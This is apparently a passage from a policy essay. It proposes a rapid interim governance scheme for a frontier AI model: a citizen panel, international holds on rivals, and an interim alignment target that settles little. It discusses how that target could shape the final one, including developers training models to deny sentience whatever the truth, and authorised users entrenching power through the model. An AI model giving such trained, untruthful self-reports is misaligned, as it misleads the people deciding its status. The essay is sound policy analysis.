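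The panel could finish in time only if its organisers had recruited and briefed it beforehand. Ireland's assembly on abortion took four months to prepare, longer than the whole quarter. The company would therefore need a commitment at level 4 in Ovadya and colleagues' scheme, under which the process would start automatically once a model could do a certain share of research. The result could be binding for a limited time. Ovadya and colleagues suggest two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark.

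Meanwhile, the government would approach the rival. If the rival is American, one order could hold both companies back. If it is Chinese, the two governments could agree that both companies will wait, with inspections to check that they do. An agreement would push back the deadline. If talks failed and the rival was about to use its own model, the regulator might let the leader go ahead in stages. Without this fallback, the leader would have a reason to abandon the process as soon as talks went badly.

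Final decisions about the values of later systems, the political rights of AI and the ownership of space can take years. Legislatures, referendums and international conventions are better suited to them than a regulator with two weeks to decide. The interim rules have to stop the company or anyone else from settling these matters alone.

A defender of speed could object that holding the new model back for a quarter would delay too much research. If the model made research one and a half times as fast, thirteen weeks with it would produce as much as 19.5 weeks without it, so the company would lose 6.5 weeks of progress, some of it on safety. The company could recover part of this by letting the model do safety research that people can check, but not train a successor. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the line between safety research and building a better model is often unclear.

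Someone who cares about broad consent could object that the schedule consults far too few people. A panel of Americans can't consent for Kenyans, who would also suffer if the model caused a catastrophe. No worldwide process could finish in thirteen weeks, so the panel should settle as little as possible.

### Whether an interim target shapes the final one

The company can't leave the alignment target completely open, because any training will give the model some tendencies. But it can choose a target that settles relatively little. For example, the model could do what its authorised users ask within the law and accept correction from a named public body. It could also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and refuse to train a successor toward goals the public body has not approved.

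The question of what AI should value in the long run would remain open. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill warns that locking in today's best guesses forever might also lock in mistakes that nobody can see yet.

Even such a limited target would influence the final choice. The authorised users might use the model to keep their position, and everyone else might depend on AI advisers whose character was shaped by early training. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an adviser could help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or refuse to. It could confirm its users' opinions or encourage them to reconsider. Standards that companies write for today's models could carry over to superintelligent advisers and so affect what people eventually decide.

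The interim target could also distort the evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers may train AI systems to deny that they are sentient, or to express a preference for servitude, whatever the truth. An assembly that later considered the rights of AI systems would then learn little by asking them. Developers could also do the opposite and build companions that act as if they have feelings when they have none.

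People's dependence on the interim system might be another obstacle. By the time a broad body is ready to replace the interim target, millions of people may have built their work or friendships around a system trained on it, and they would have a legitimate reason to resist the change. Ovadya and colleagues include major changes to models that many people depend on, economically or emotionally, among the decisions that may call for a democratic process.

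This kind of influence isn't necessarily lock-in. South Africa's interim constitution heavily shaped the permanent one, yet an elected parliament still wrote and adopted the final text. An interim target does more serious damage if it makes a proper decision later much less likely. Using the earlier invented numbers, if there is a 90% chance of a good final decision without an interim target, waiting is worth 83 points. An interim target is worth 87 if the chance stays at 90%, because it is better than the default if no final decision ever comes. But if its beneficiaries obstruct the final decision and the chance falls below about 77%, the interim target is worse than waiting.

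Some precautions could keep that chance high. The company could preserve a copy of the model from before it was trained on the interim target, so that a later body could restart from it. People choosing the final target could take advice from several companies' systems, including some trained to challenge their users. Developers could avoid training models to give fixed answers about their own sentience. The authorised users are harder to guard against, because a later body can retrain the model only if they hand it over. From the first week, therefore, a court or legislature should have the power to remove these users, and the computers should be where its officers can reach them.
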